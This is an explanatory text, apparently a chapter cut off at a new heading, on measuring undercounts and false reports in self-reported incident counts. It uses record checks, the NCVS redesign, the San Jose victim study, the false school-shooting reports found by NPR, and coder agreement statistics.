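# Checking self-reported incident counts against independent records

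## Self-reported incident counts and how they can be checked

A self-reported incident count is a total obtained by asking people or organisations how often incidents such as robberies, work injuries, armed attacks or accidents happened. Governments and researchers use these counts because nobody keeps a complete list of such events. The totals are often too low. Researchers estimate the shortfall by comparing the self-report with an independent record, which is a record of the same kind of incident made by someone outside the respondent's control, without using the respondent's account. Hospital admissions and newspaper reports can serve as independent records. Police files can too, although they often begin with the victim's own complaint.

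In July 1966, interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center, an American survey organisation, visited 10,000 households to ask about crime. *Self-Report Surveys as Measures of Crime and Criminal Victimization* (Cantor and Lynch, 2000) reproduces the robbery question. Interviewers asked whether, in the past twelve months, anyone had used force or the threat of force to take, or try to take, money or property from the respondent or another member of the household. They gave a bicycle taken forcibly from a child and a violent purse snatching as examples of what would count.

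Suppose a survey respondent's son was robbed of his bicycle by some older boys in the spring. The national total will include the robbery only if she knows about it (he may have told her he left the bicycle at the park), remembers it when an interviewer comes to her door months later, thinks of it as robbery rather than bullying, and is willing to report it.

### How an incident drops out of the count

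An incident must be noticed, remembered, recognised as the thing the question is about, and told. The reporting rate, which is the share of all incidents that appear in the self-report, is the product of the four chances:

reporting rate = P(noticed) × P(remembered) × P(recognised) × P(told)

If the four chances are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, respondents notice 800 out of 1,000 robberies, still remember 720 at the interview, recognise 504 as robberies and tell the interviewer about 302. The reporting rate is about 0.30, so the true total is more than three times the reported one, even though none of the four chances looks alarming alone.

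The probability at each stage applies only to incidents that passed the earlier stages. This matters when the probabilities come from different studies. For example, people who reported a crime to the police are more likely than other victims to remember it, so testing only their memory overestimates how often victims in general remember.

Slow harms are the clearest example of incidents that people fail to notice. Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, describe the route from a workplace injury to an official statistic as a series of filters, a model they took from earlier Australian research. A worker whose disease takes years to produce symptoms never gets past the first filter, because she does not know that she is ill.

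Victims forget crimes more often than one might expect, given how unpleasant crime is. Biderman (1967) observed in *Surveys of Population Samples for Estimating Crime Incidence* that being a victim is infrequent and usually not very salient in a person's life. He had evidence from a 1966 pilot survey in Washington, D.C., in which interviewers read out a long list of short cues, mostly one to five words each, and left time to think after every one. That survey found an annual rate of 0.80 incidents per respondent, while the National Opinion Research Center's survey, which used long, legalistic questions, found 0.08 in central cities. Part of this tenfold gap may not be due to memory, since the Washington interviewers worked in different neighbourhoods and also gave cues for fraud, vandalism and other offences outside the main police categories. Still, Cantor and Lynch report that more specific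 prompts and longer pauses brought out many more incidents, including serious ones.

Even experts can fail to recognize an incident. Azaroff and her co-authors cite a study of 67 medical charts of asthma patients, in which researchers judged 14 cases to be work-related. The treating physicians had asked two of those 14 patients about their jobs and had noted work-related symptoms in none of the 14. Surveys of family violence show a similar problem on a larger scale. According to a comparison quoted by Cantor and Lynch, surveys introduced to respondents as being about family conflict find an average rate of violence among family members of 16 percent, while the US government's National Crime Survey, introduced as being about crime, found 0.9 percent. Many people evidently do not think of a blow from a husband or brother as a crime, although the two kinds of survey also differ in other ways,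 including how many questions they devote to violence.

People may also be unwilling to report an incident. Many National Crime Survey interviews took place with other members of the household present, and in a case of domestic violence one of them may have been the offender. At work, the more common risk of answering honestly is losing a job. Azaroff and colleagues review another study, of 98 employees at several industrial sites. More than 85 percent had had a work-related injury or illness, and 30 percent had lost time or worked under restrictions because of one, but fewer than 5 percent had officially reported anything. The employees said they feared discipline and being seen as complainers, and a company target of zero reported injuries was also an obstacle.

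The product accounts only for incidents that the survey misses. Surveys also pick up false reports, which are reported incidents that did not occur or do not meet the definition, whether or not the respondent is lying. For example, a respondent may place a robbery from fourteen months ago inside the past twelve, an error survey researchers call telescoping. The survey count is therefore the reporting rate times the true number of incidents, plus the number of false reports.

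### Who is answering

Victims know what happened to them, so their losses come mainly from memory, from recognition and from reluctance to talk.

Bystanders answer on behalf of other people, such as a village leader describing attacks on the village or a parent reporting for a whole household. They have less to be ashamed of, but they may never have heard of the incident. When the US Census Bureau tried having one person report for everyone at an address, that person mentioned far fewer crimes than household members did when interviewed individually. The National Crime Survey therefore interviewed everyone aged twelve or over, despite the expense.

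An organisation that reports on its own conduct, such as an employer logging injuries on its premises or an AI developer disclosing what its own models did, may have a better view of the incidents than any outsider, but it also has the strongest reasons to keep the number down. An incident reaches outsiders through its count only if an employee tells a supervisor and the organisation then reports it. In the American system that Azaroff and her co-authors describe, a low recorded injury rate could spare a firm government inspections and help its managers get bonuses and promotions.

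Researchers disagree about how many incidents self-reported counts miss. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which collects employers' logged injuries in an annual survey, acknowledges that some studies put the undercount at 20 to 70 percent of all cases, while others find it small.

### Reports set beside records

Suppose a survey of a town yields 60 reported robberies, the police have recorded 50 for the same people and period, and 30 robberies appear in both lists. Deciding which entries in two lists describe the same incident is called record linkage. Once someone has done it, the results fit a two-by-two table:

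| | In the police record | Not in the police record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the self-report** | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| **Not in the self-report** | 20 | unknown | unknown |
| **Total** | 50 | unknown | unknown |

The match rate is the share of police-recorded incidents that also appear in the self-report, here 30 out of 50, or 60 percent. The undercount is the number of incidents that occurred but are missing from a count. If the 20 incidents that only the police recorded were genuine robberies, the survey's undercount is 20 plus the unknown number in the empty cell, which both sources missed. The police undercount is that same unknown number plus the genuine robberies among the 30 incidents that only the survey picked up.

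The police have no record of those 30, but Anne Schneider's work in Portland, Oregon, gives good reasons not to treat them as false reports. In a 1977 study, which Lehnen and Skogan (1981) excerpt in *The National Crime Survey*, she searched the police files for 476 incidents that survey respondents said the police knew about. Her team checked the address of each crime, then the five square blocks around it, and searched by name where the respondent had given one. They found a definite match for 212. For 77, the address was too vague to search. In 160 cases, they found no record of the victim or the event. Another 21 led to a report about the right household but the wrong incident. In the last six, the police had known of the event but had written no separate report on it, which happened with burglaries in apartment and boarding houses, where officers wrote up the most serious theft and mentioned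 the other victims in the narrative.

Of the 399 incidents that the team could search for, 187 had no match, a little under half. The reason is clear only for the six that officers had included in another report. Some of the 160 may be inventions or mistakes. Others may be real robberies that the victim wrongly said she had reported to the police, or that she did report but nobody recorded.

Self-reported arrests are also hard to verify. *Comparison of Self-Report and Official Data for Measuring Crime* (Thornberry and Krohn, 2003) discusses a study in which 21 percent of the people with no arrest on file said that police had arrested them. The respondents could be wrong, but the files could also be missing arrests because of sealed records, aliases or clerical errors. Thornberry and Krohn argue more generally that crime has no gold standard comparable to an accurate scale for checking self-reported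 weight, so researchers can only compare one flawed measure with another.

The match rate equals the reporting rate only if respondents are as likely to report incidents that the police recorded as incidents that the police did not record. If all 60 reports in the example are genuine, the two lists together contain 80 robberies, and the reporting rate is at most 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. If another 20 robberies are on neither list, the reporting rate is 60 percent, and if another 70 are, it is 40 percent. The match rate is 60 percent in all three cases. The match rate also depends on how strictly reports are matched to records. In one national study of young people that Thornberry and Krohn describe, 32 percent of the offences in arrest records had no counterpart in the self-reports under a tight matching rule, compared with 22 percent under a looser one.

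Researchers have four main designs for filling in the table. They can compare the survey's total for a place and period with the record-keeper's, without checking whether the two contain the same incidents. In a forward record check, they search the files for each incident that respondents reported, as Schneider did. In a reverse record check, they start from the files and interview people known to have had an incident to see whether they mention it. In capture-recapture, they use the overlap between several lists to estimate how many incidents appear on none of them.

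A survey's total can match the true total because its errors cancel out. If all 30 unmatched reports in the example are false and 10 robberies are missing from both lists, then 60 robberies took place, the same number the survey counted. Yet half of the survey's reports are false, and half of the real robberies are missing from it. A reverse record check in the same town would show that respondents left out 20 of the 50 recorded robberies, but it would not detect any of the false reports because it starts with incidents already on file.

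In *Inferring health interview response bias from imperfect record checks*, Marquis (1978) raised this kind of objection to research on hospital stays. He argued that when a design looks at only part of the table, ordinary random error can determine how large the bias appears to be. He re-examined the evidence that people under-report when they answer for someone else or when time has passed, and suggested that for hospital stays both effects may be small or absent. His objection to one-sided checks also applies to crime, but his conclusion about these two effects may not, because a hospital stay is much harder to forget or misclassify than a scuffle.

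### The dark figure

In *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, Biderman and Reiss (1967) use the criminologists' term "dark figure" for occurrences that count as crime by some criterion but do not appear in the statistics of the agency that supplied the data. They describe a dispute between "realists", who wanted statistics to cover as much as possible of the crime that really takes place, and "institutionalists", who held that crime has a valid meaning only through society's organised response to it. Biderman and Reiss thought that which incidents a new method selects matters more than how many it uncovers. This also applies to surveys, because a survey organisation defines, captures and processes events before they become data.

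Both victims and police contribute to the dark figure of unrecorded crime. In the Washington pilot, researchers excluded every incident that respondents said had not come to police attention, but the survey rates were still far above the police rates for the same precincts. They concluded that crimes the police knew of but did not record might account for more of the dark figure than crimes nobody reported to them. That conclusion depends on respondents being right about what the police knew, which proved hard to confirm in Portland.

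The dark figure affects forecasts through the base rate, the past frequency of an event, which is usually where a forecast starts. A forecaster who uses the 302 reported robberies from the earlier example as the base rate for next year starts at less than a third of the true level, and the forecast will stay too low until they correct for the reporting rate. If the question is how many robberies people will report next year, 302 is the right starting point. Reports also distort the mix of incidents. Azaroff and her co-authors point out that minor injuries drop out at each filter more readily than severe ones, so a forecaster working from reports will tend to expect too few incidents and overestimate their average severity.

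Changes in the reporting rate can cause the same error in trends. The two presidential commissions behind the 1966 surveys hoped to persuade more citizens to report crimes, and they realised that success would raise the police figures even if crime had not risen. The surveys were supposed to solve this problem, but changes in their methods have also shifted the figures. When the National Crime Survey introduced new screening questions and more computer-assisted telephone interviewing in 1992, the level of crime it measured rose by between 50 and 200 percent, depending on the type of crime.

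## Defining an incident so that everyone counts the same thing

When respondents have to guess what counts as an incident, some leave out events the researcher wanted to count, and others report events the researcher didn't mean to include. A vague question can therefore make the count too high or too low.

### Nearly 240 school shootings, 11 confirmed

US public schools must complete the Education Department's Civil Rights Data Collection survey every two years. For the 2015–16 school year, all of them had to report for the first time whether there had been "at least one incident" at the school "that involved a shooting". The definition covered any discharge of a weapon, even if nobody was hurt, including at school-sponsored events and on school buses. In spring 2018, the department reported that nearly 240 schools had answered yes.

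For *The School Shootings That Weren't* (2018), journalists at NPR, the US public radio network, spent three months contacting every one of those schools. They confirmed 11 shootings from the schools' answers and media reports. In 161 cases, the school or district said that no incident had happened or could not confirm one. At least four more cases involved an incident that did not meet the definition. About a quarter of the schools never replied.

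NPR's conclusion that more than two-thirds of the reported incidents never happened slightly overstates the evidence, because the 161 include schools that merely could not confirm a shooting. Still, the count was clearly far too high. *Data sources make it difficult to know how many school shootings happen* (2018), a companion analysis by the research organisation Child Trends, gives the exact number of schools that answered yes as 235. If the 161 and the four were all wrong, only about 70 of the 235 reports would be correct, even if every school that did not respond had a real shooting. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that contacted the schools separately, also confirmed 11 shootings, and more than 138 schools told it that their report was a mistake.

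Some of the mistakes were clerical. Cleveland's school district reported 37 shootings, apparently because someone had entered the number of schools reporting possession of a knife or firearm on the wrong line. Ventura, in California, reported 26, and an assistant superintendent there guessed that "someone pushed the wrong button". The two districts account for 63 reports, more than a quarter of the national total.

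Other mistakes concerned what counts as a shooting, or where and when it happened. A Florida middle school reported a shooting after a student posted a photo of himself at home, on a Saturday, holding a gun. In DeKalb County, Georgia, the police reports behind the district's entries described a toy cap gun fired on a school bus, a shooting at a high school that the survey data placed at a middle school of the same name, and a shooting in August 2016, after the survey's reference period had ended. A Wisconsin district had written to ask whether a paintball fight between willing students was an attack with a weapon or possession of a firearm.

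The form made such confusion likely. The preceding question covered a long list of offences, some involving "a firearm or explosive device" and others "a weapon". A 2014 research report, commissioned to improve the survey, had already recorded districts' complaints that key terms were unclear and that the categories did not match those in their state reports. Florida, for example, asked its schools to report weapons possession, so an administrator working from state reports may have had no separate figure for shots fired.

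When events are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false reports than true ones. The survey covered 96,360 schools. If one school in 500 reported a shooting by mistake, the count would include about 193 false reports, however few shootings there really were.

The U.S. Department of Education replied that it relies on districts for accurate information, and a spokeswoman described the data as "self-reported and self-certified". When the Santa Monica-Malibu district asked to withdraw reports of four shootings that nobody there could remember, officials refused because the correction period had closed, but offered to attach a note to the data. They also told NPR that they would not republish the original report, *School Climate and Safety* (2018). They reissued it in May 2019, but the revised version still gives a figure of "nearly 230" schools, so most of the false reports seem to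 remain in it.

The survey probably missed real shootings as well. Everytown for Gun Safety, an advocacy group that relies on media reports, listed 29 school shootings for the same year, and only seven schools appeared on both lists. Some of the others may have taken place at private schools, which did not have to complete the survey, or may not have met the federal definition. If neither explanation applies to any of them, schools left out about three-quarters of the shootings on Everytown's list. Other questions in the survey also produced undercounts. New York City reported no school arrests for 2017–18, while the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, found nearly 1,200 in police records.

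The sources counted different kinds of shootings, so better data entry would not have made their totals agree. Child Trends notes that for the same school year, the Washington Post counted 10 shootings and the FBI counted two. The FBI was looking for active shooters, and it excluded gang-related and drug-related shootings and accidental discharges.

### More cues, more crime

For 18 months from January 1992, the US government asked half of the respondents in its National Crime Survey a new set of questions and the other half the old ones. Because both versions ran at the same time, a real change in crime cannot explain the difference between their results.

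The old interview had a question about whether anyone had beaten the respondent up, attacked them or hit them with something such as a rock or bottle, but none of its six questions on violence mentioned rape. In the new version, interviewers listed possible weapons, including a frying pan and scissors, then asked about thrown objects, grabbing, punching, choking, rape, sexual assault and face-to-face threats. They added, "Please mention it even if you were not certain it was a crime." A separate question covered unwanted sexual activity forced on the respondent by a stranger, a casual acquaintance or someone they knew well.

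*Effects of the Redesign on Victimization Estimates* (Kindermann, Lynch and Cantor, 1997) compared the two halves of the sample for 1992. The rates below are per 1,000 people for the first four crimes and per 1,000 households for the rest.

| Crime | Old questions | New questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape | 0.7 | 1.8 | +157% |
| Simple assault | 16.5 | 28.9 | +75% |
| Aggravated assault | 9.0 | 11.1 | +23% |
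| Robbery | 5.9 | 6.1 | not significant |
| Household theft | 195.5 | 248.2 | +27% |
| Burglary | 48.9 | 58.6 | +20% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 20.1 | 18.5 | not significant |

Most of these increases are smaller than the 50 to 200 percent that Cantor and Lynch later gave for the redesign as a whole. The rates of robbery and car theft hardly changed, presumably because people already knew that these were crimes. The rate of violence by strangers was 1.4 times as high under the new questions as under the old ones, while the rate of violence by people the victim knew was 1.8 times as high. Kindermann and colleagues call violence by people the victim knew "gray-area" events, because they have all the elements of a crime but do not fit the popular picture of one.

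The comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording because the use of computer-assisted telephone interviewing also increased. This method made it harder for interviewers to skip cues, and earlier experiments had found that this method alone increased reporting. But a general improvement in interviewing would not obviously double the reported rate of rape and leave the robbery rate unchanged.

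The new questions also changed who appeared to be at risk. Reported victimisation generally rose more among groups with traditionally low rates, such as white and higher-income respondents, so the old survey had made the gaps between groups look wider. Kindermann and colleagues suggest that more of the violence against young black respondents was robbery or another equally unambiguous crime, which the old questions already picked up, though they say this needs further analysis.

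The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which sponsors the survey, has since rewritten the questionnaire again. *The Future of the NCVS* (Truman and Morgan, 2025) lists better measurement and classification of crime among the aims. In 2024 the Bureau again gave each version to about half the households, to measure how much the new one changes the rates and decide whether the agency needs to adjust for the break in the series (Bureau of Justice Statistics, *NCVS Redesign 2025 Supporting Statement A*, 2024).

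### Events that respondents would not call crimes

Researchers on violence against women have gone further than the 1992 redesign. They use behaviourally specific questions, which describe an act and ask whether it happened, so the respondent does not have to decide whether it was a crime. For instance, one question in the Sexual Experiences Survey is whether the respondent has had unwanted sex because a man gave her alcohol or drugs.

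Cantor and Lynch describe a comparison between the crime survey and the National Violence Against Women Study, whose interviewers gave many cues for rape and partner violence. That study found higher rates of both, while the crime survey generally found higher rates of other physical assaults. These differences partly reflect which types of incident each questionnaire gave cues for.

Specific questions may bring in events that are not crimes. A woman could truthfully answer yes to the question about alcohol and drugs after an encounter in which the man broke no law, since the question does not cover his intent or what she communicated to him. Cantor and Lynch accept the general point, and think that as questions get broader, it becomes harder to defend methodologists' usual assumption that the questionnaire that finds more crime is the better one. Surveys of offenders have the same problem.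 Thornberry and Krohn report that young people have listed hiding a classmate's books as theft and roughhousing with a sibling as serious assault.

Asking victims whether they think an event was a crime does not ensure that they all count the same thing. Biderman argued that whether victims see an event as a crime, or as a matter for the authorities, depends partly on whether they expect the authorities to respond the way they want. If so, a count of the events that victims call crimes partly measures their confidence in the police.

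A better solution is to have respondents recall events and analysts classify them. The crime survey's interviewers first ask broad questions to bring events to mind, then fill in a form for each event, covering what happened, when, where and who did it. Analysts use the form to decide whether the event is a crime and of what type. They can also publish counts under both a narrow and a broad definition, so readers don't have to accept one view of the doubtful cases. Many other victim surveys skip the second step and count every yes as a crime, as the school survey did. Asking for the date and a one-sentence description would probably have exposed many of the school survey's false reports.

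### The choices a definition must settle

Anyone defining an incident, including a legislator writing a law on AI incidents, has to choose a unit of counting, a severity threshold and a reference period, and decide how to treat attempts, repeated incidents and disputed cases.

The unit counted can change the total greatly. Suppose the same three men carry out four hold-ups on a town's buses in one week, robbing five passengers on Monday, three on Tuesday, two on Thursday and two on Saturday. The police open one case for the whole spree. The bus company logs four events. In a survey of every passenger, 12 people each report a robbery. All three counts are correct, but a researcher who compared the survey with the company's log without checking the units would conclude that the company had missed two-thirds of the robberies.

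Counting sites gives yet another total. If two of the hold-ups took place on the same bus, three buses had an incident. The school survey used this unit, so a school with five shootings would have counted the same as a school with one. The safest approach is to collect the date, place and number of victims for every event, because researchers can then convert the total into whatever unit the independent record uses.

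The severity threshold matters because minor incidents are common. Simple assaults, in which the offender has no weapon and the victim has at most a minor injury, made up 58 percent of the violent crime measured with the new questions in 1992. Attempts made up more than two-thirds of that violent crime, so including them produces a count several times as high as counting only completed crimes. Near misses, such as a gun that jams, also need an explicit rule, because some respondents will judge them by the danger and others by the outcome.

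Repeated incidents are hard to count because victims may be unable to tell them apart. Someone whose partner hits her most weeks cannot give a date for every assault. The National Crime Survey originally let interviewers treat three or more similar incidents as a "series", which it left out of the main count. In the survey's first years this removed an estimated 20 to 30 percent of reported personal victimisations. Researchers went back to these respondents and found that victims could describe each incident when asked in most series of five or fewer, but not in most longer series. The Census Bureau then raised the threshold to six.

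The reference period needs an end as well as a beginning. Before 1992, interviewers asked about the six months up to the end of the previous month. Respondents often reported crimes from the current month as if they had happened in that period, so the redesigned survey asks about crimes up to the day of the interview.

Finally, someone has to rule on doubtful cases, preferably the same person or team for all of them. The National Academy of Sciences panel that reviewed the crime survey in the 1970s objected that field interviewers, rather than analysts, were deciding what counted as a series. In the school survey, local staff across more than 17,000 districts made the decisions.

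### Testing the definition on 50 cases

A researcher can test a definition before using it. Two people independently read the same 50 short case descriptions and mark each one as an incident or not. They should resemble the people who will do the real counting, and they should not discuss the cases first. Suppose they answer as follows:

| | Second coder: incident | Second coder: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
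| **First coder: incident** | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| **First coder: not** | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| **Total** | 20 | 30 | 50 |

They agree on 41 of the 50 cases, or 82 percent. But two people who guessed would also agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, 0.82, and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. The first coder says "incident" half the time and the second 40 percent of the time. By chance, both would say "incident" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of cases and both would say "not" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. With only 50 cases, the approximate 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.43 to 0.85.

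The correction matters most when incidents are rare. If two coders agree on one incident and 45 non-incidents, and each marks two more cases as incidents that the other rejects, they agree 92 percent of the time, but kappa is only 0.29. They agreed on only one of the five cases that either of them marked as an incident. The 50 descriptions should therefore include plenty of real incidents and borderline cases, even if these are rare in practice.

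The nine disagreements in the table are more useful than the score. The first coder counted 25 incidents and the second 20, so the choice of coder alone would raise the total by a quarter. If most of the seven cases that only the first coder accepted turn out to be attempts, the definition needs a clearer rule on attempts. After rewriting the definition, the researcher should repeat the test with new cases, since the coders will remember the old ones.

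Coders can agree at a high rate and still be wrong, as when two coders both count a toy cap gun as a firearm. The researcher should decide the correct answers for some of the cases in advance and check each coder's answers against them.

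## Measuring what individual respondents leave out

Respondents leave out fewer incidents when the questions are clear, but they still leave out some. To find out how many, researchers can use a reverse record check. They draw a sample of cases from police or hospital files, and interviewers question each person as they would any other respondent. The interviewers must not know what the files contain, because someone who knew that a man was robbed in June might keep prompting him until he remembered it. The researchers then compare the answers with the files and score each case as mentioned or not mentioned.

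### 620 crime victims in San Jose

The US Census Bureau ran a check of this kind in January 1971, while the government was planning the National Crime Survey. The US Department of Justice published the results in *San Jose Methods Test of Known Crime Victims* (1972), written mainly by Anthony Turner.

The sample consisted of 620 people who appeared as victims in San Jose police reports from 1970. The cases covered all twelve months, with roughly equal numbers of burglaries, robberies, assaults and larcenies (thefts without force or a break-in), and half as many rapes. The sample excluded businesses, victims under 16 and people living outside the county. The interviewers were also conducting a general survey of about 5,000 households in the county with the same questionnaire. They did not know that these names came from the police. They asked about crimes "during 1970". Research staff then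 compared each questionnaire with the police report, because many respondents mentioned a crime other than the one in the file.

Interviewers completed 394 of the 620 interviews.

| Crime in police file | Victims interviewed | Mentioned the crime | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 104 | 94 | 90% |
| Larceny | 84 | 68 | 81% |
| Robbery | 80 | 61 | 76% |
| Rape | 45 | 30 | 67% |
| Assault | 81 | 39 | 48% |
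| All | 394 | 292 | 74% |

The 74 percent is an average for this sample, not for crime in San Jose. The police recorded fewer than 200 rapes and several thousand burglaries in the city in 1970, so a sample in the true proportions would have given burglary far more weight. The rates for individual crimes are more useful.

The questionnaire never mentioned rape, because its designers expected a public outcry if government interviewers asked about it. They relied instead on asking whether anyone had knifed, shot at or otherwise attacked the respondent. Five of the 30 rape victims who mentioned the incident described it in a way that led staff to classify it as assault, although the police had recorded all five cases as attempted rapes.

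For violent crimes, the match rate depended heavily on the victim's relationship to the offender. Victims mentioned 74 of 99 crimes by strangers (75 percent), 45 of 78 by people they knew (58 percent) and 4 of 18 by relatives (22 percent). The 95 percent interval for relatives is wide, about 9 to 45 percent, because there were only 18 cases, but its upper end is still well below the rate for acquaintances.

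The difference between strangers and acquaintances is harder to interpret. For assaults alone, victims mentioned 13 of 24 by strangers and 21 of 38 by acquaintances, or about 55 percent of each. The overall difference comes from rape and robbery, partly because more than half of the crimes by strangers were robberies, which victims mention fairly readily. All 18 crimes by relatives were assaults, so the low rate for relatives is not affected by a mix of crime types.

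Wesley Skogan's *Issues in the Measurement of Victimization* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 1981), a review of 15 years of research on victim surveys, describes a Canadian record check that found a similar pattern. Victims mentioned 71 percent of assaults by strangers, 56 percent of those by acquaintances and 29 percent of those by relatives. These figures agree with San Jose's assault figures for relatives and acquaintances but not for strangers. Skogan calls the Canadian and San Jose results extraordinarily similar, but he compares Canadian assaults with San Jose violent crimes of every type.

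### Crimes from outside the period

Every case in the San Jose sample took place in 1970, so the check could not detect respondents who reported a crime from 1969 as if it had happened in 1970. Researchers need cases from just before the reference period to measure this kind of telescoping.

An earlier Census Bureau test, in Washington, D.C., in March 1970, had included some victims whose crimes predated the period they were asked about. Richard Dodge describes the test in the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *National Crime Surveys* (1987). Interviewers asked one group about the past six months, although the police had recorded their crimes seven or eight months earlier. Nine of the 52 victims (17 percent) misdated the crime to within those six months. Interviewers asked another group, whose crimes were 13 or 14 months old, about the past twelve months, and 10 of 48 (21 percent) misdated the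 crime to within that period.

The usual remedy is a bounding interview. In the National Crime Survey, interviewers returned to the same addresses every six months. Staff left the crimes reported at the first visit out of the published rates but kept a list of them. At the second visit, interviewers asked what had happened since the first. If a respondent described a burglary already on the list, staff could remove the duplicate.

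For the first half of 1973, unbounded interviews produced crime rates about a third higher than bounded ones. Households at their first interview reported 84.0 personal crimes per 1,000 people, while households with an earlier interview reported 64.3. The rates of household crimes, such as burglary, were 137.6 and 103.2. Telescoping may not account for the whole difference, because people who have been interviewed before may have learned that each crime they mention leads to more questions.

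The Bureau did not apply the method fully. It treated an address as bounded once it had interviewed anybody there, so a family that moved in later also counted as bounded. Skogan cites an analysis in which 17 to 19 percent of interviews in most periods were falsely bounded in this way. A third of all crimes in the survey came from unbounded interviews, partly because of telescoping and partly because people who have recently moved report more crime.

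Bounding also doesn't help with crimes that respondents misdate within the six-month period. Respondents placed 28 percent of incidents in the most recent month, four times as many as in the earliest. Researchers in London tried to improve the dates by first asking each person about the past year's holidays, illnesses, marriages and job changes. When a crime came up later, the interviewer could ask whether it happened before or after one of these events, such as a daughter's wedding. The London victims telescoped less than the American ones.

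Telescoping can also cancel out omissions. If respondents mention about three-quarters of the crimes in the period, as in San Jose, and an unbounded interview inflates the total by a third, the survey count will be almost exactly right.

### Injuries on hospital records

Researchers in New Zealand have checked self-reported injuries in the same way. The Dunedin Multidisciplinary Health and Development Study has followed 1,037 people born in the city in 1972 and 1973. In *Validity of self reported crashes and injuries in a longitudinal study*, Begg, Langley and Williams cite two early checks of the study's self-reports against a local hospital's accident and emergency records. The self-reports included 49 percent of the recorded injuries at age 9 and 61 percent at age 13.

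At age 21, the participants answered questions about the previous three years, and the researchers compared their answers with national records of hospital admissions. Participants reported 25 of 29 unintentional injuries (86 percent) and six of nine assaults (67 percent), but only one of seven self-inflicted injuries (14 percent). The early checks covered anyone treated in the emergency department, while the later one covered only injuries serious enough for hospital admission, so the rise from 49 to 86 percent does not show that people become better respondents as they grow up.

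Begg and colleagues say the rates at 21 may be too high for other populations because the participants had been answering such questions since childhood, and because the person who matched the reports to the records could see both. Five of the six self-inflicted injuries that participants left out were drug overdoses, which they may have wanted to keep private or may not have thought of as injuries.

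The same interviews show how a difference in definitions can look like an omission. Only 25 of the 51 traffic crashes in participants' police records matched a self-report. But the interviewers had asked only about crashes in which someone was hurt and sought medical attention, while the police records also included some crashes with minor, untreated injuries.

### People who never give an interview

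A reverse record check usually tests only the victims whom interviewers manage to question. In San Jose, interviewers questioned 64 percent of the sample, compared with about 97 percent of households in the general survey. They could not locate most of the rest. Some victims move after a crime, and some give the police a false address because they fear retaliation or want nothing more to do with the case. In London, researchers found only 43 percent of the victims they looked for.

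The match rate for the whole San Jose sample could be anywhere from 47 percent, if none of the 226 victims who were not interviewed would have mentioned the crime, to 84 percent, if all of them would have.

*Measuring serious violence perpetration* (Cornish, Teyhan and colleagues, 2025) shows who tends to be missing by linking police records to a British cohort of people born around Bristol in 1991 and 1992, whom researchers have followed since before birth. Because the study concerns violence that people committed, its respondents had more reason than victims to keep quiet. The police records covered all 12,662 people in the linked sample, whether or not they were still answering questionnaires.

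Cohort members with a police record of serious violence were less likely to take part in the study. Among males with such a record before age 20, 11 percent attended the study's clinic at 17, compared with 36 percent of other males. At 25, 4 percent completed a questionnaire, compared with 22 percent of other males. Among females, the shares were 17 and 46 percent at the clinic, and 20 and 43 percent for the questionnaire. Family background explains part of the difference, but a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the mother's education, housing, social class and similar factors. At 17, 115 cohort members had a police record of serious violence in the past year, and only 14 of them had answered the questions about it.

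The researchers then used each person's police record and family background to estimate the missing answers with a statistical model. This raised the estimated share of 17-year-old males who had been violent in the past year from 12 to 16 percent. The model cannot correct for participants who hid their violence, because it is fitted to the answers participants gave.

Of the males who answered at least once, 483 reported serious violence at some point, and 8 percent of them had a police record for it. Of the 1,976 who never reported any, 1 percent had one. Those percentages amount to roughly 39 and 20 people, so about two-thirds of the males with a record had reported some violence. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 55 to 80 percent. The test is also lenient, because it counts a man who reported a fight at 18 as a match even if his police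 record is for a robbery at 23.

Self-reports still showed far more violence than police files did. At age 20, 12.9 percent of the males who answered reported serious violence in the past year, while the police figure for males never exceeded 1.7 percent at any age. Participants counted as violent if they had punched someone intending to really hurt them or had carried a weapon for protection, whereas the police figure covers only charges, cautions and similar outcomes for more serious offences.

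### Forgetting and concealment

A victim who does not mention an assault may have forgotten it or may be hiding it. Both omissions are scored the same way, but they need different remedies. A shorter reference period helps people who forget, but not a woman who hides an assault because her violent husband is in the next room.

The age of a crime can help show why victims leave it out, since people forget more as time passes, while shame or fear need not change. The appendix tables of the San Jose report show that victims mentioned 82 percent of crimes from the last three months of 1970 and 67 percent of those from the first three. Skogan reports a much steeper fall, from 69 to 30 percent, but his figures exclude crimes that victims mentioned but misdated. People lose track of dates much faster than they forget crimes. Even for crimes from the last three months of the year, victims named the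 right month in only 59 percent of cases.

Forgetting alone probably does not explain why victims so often left out incidents involving relatives, since reporting fell by only 15 percentage points over a year, while the gap between strangers and relatives was more than 50 points. The figures for assault as a whole are less clear. Victims mentioned 13 of 18 assaults from the last three months of the year but only 26 of 63 from the previous nine. If they had been hiding assaults from the start, they should have left out recent ones just as often. Victims may forget many assaults, or they may become less willing to talk once they have made peace with the attacker. With only 18 recent cases, the difference may also be partly due to chance.

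Skogan leans towards the view that victims conceal these incidents. He doubts that they failed to see a fight with a relative as a crime, because the police had accepted these incidents as genuine crimes. His argument is weaker when someone else, such as a neighbour, called the police, since the victim may never have regarded the incident as a crime. In Dodge's Washington test, respondents had personally reported 75 percent of the burglaries they mentioned but only 58 percent of the assaults.

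Some respondents have admitted concealing incidents. Each month, the Census Bureau interviewed small samples of respondents a second time and asked them to explain any inconsistent answers. One said they had not dared to talk about the incident in the first interview because their mother was in the room.

Other respondents leave out crimes to save effort. In an early experiment in Washington, interviewers either filled in a detailed form as soon as the respondent recognised a type of crime from a card, or went through the whole list of crimes first and filled in the forms afterwards. Respondents reported two and a half times as many incidents with the second method, presumably because they did not find out until the end of the list that every yes meant more questions.

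### Asking without learning the answer

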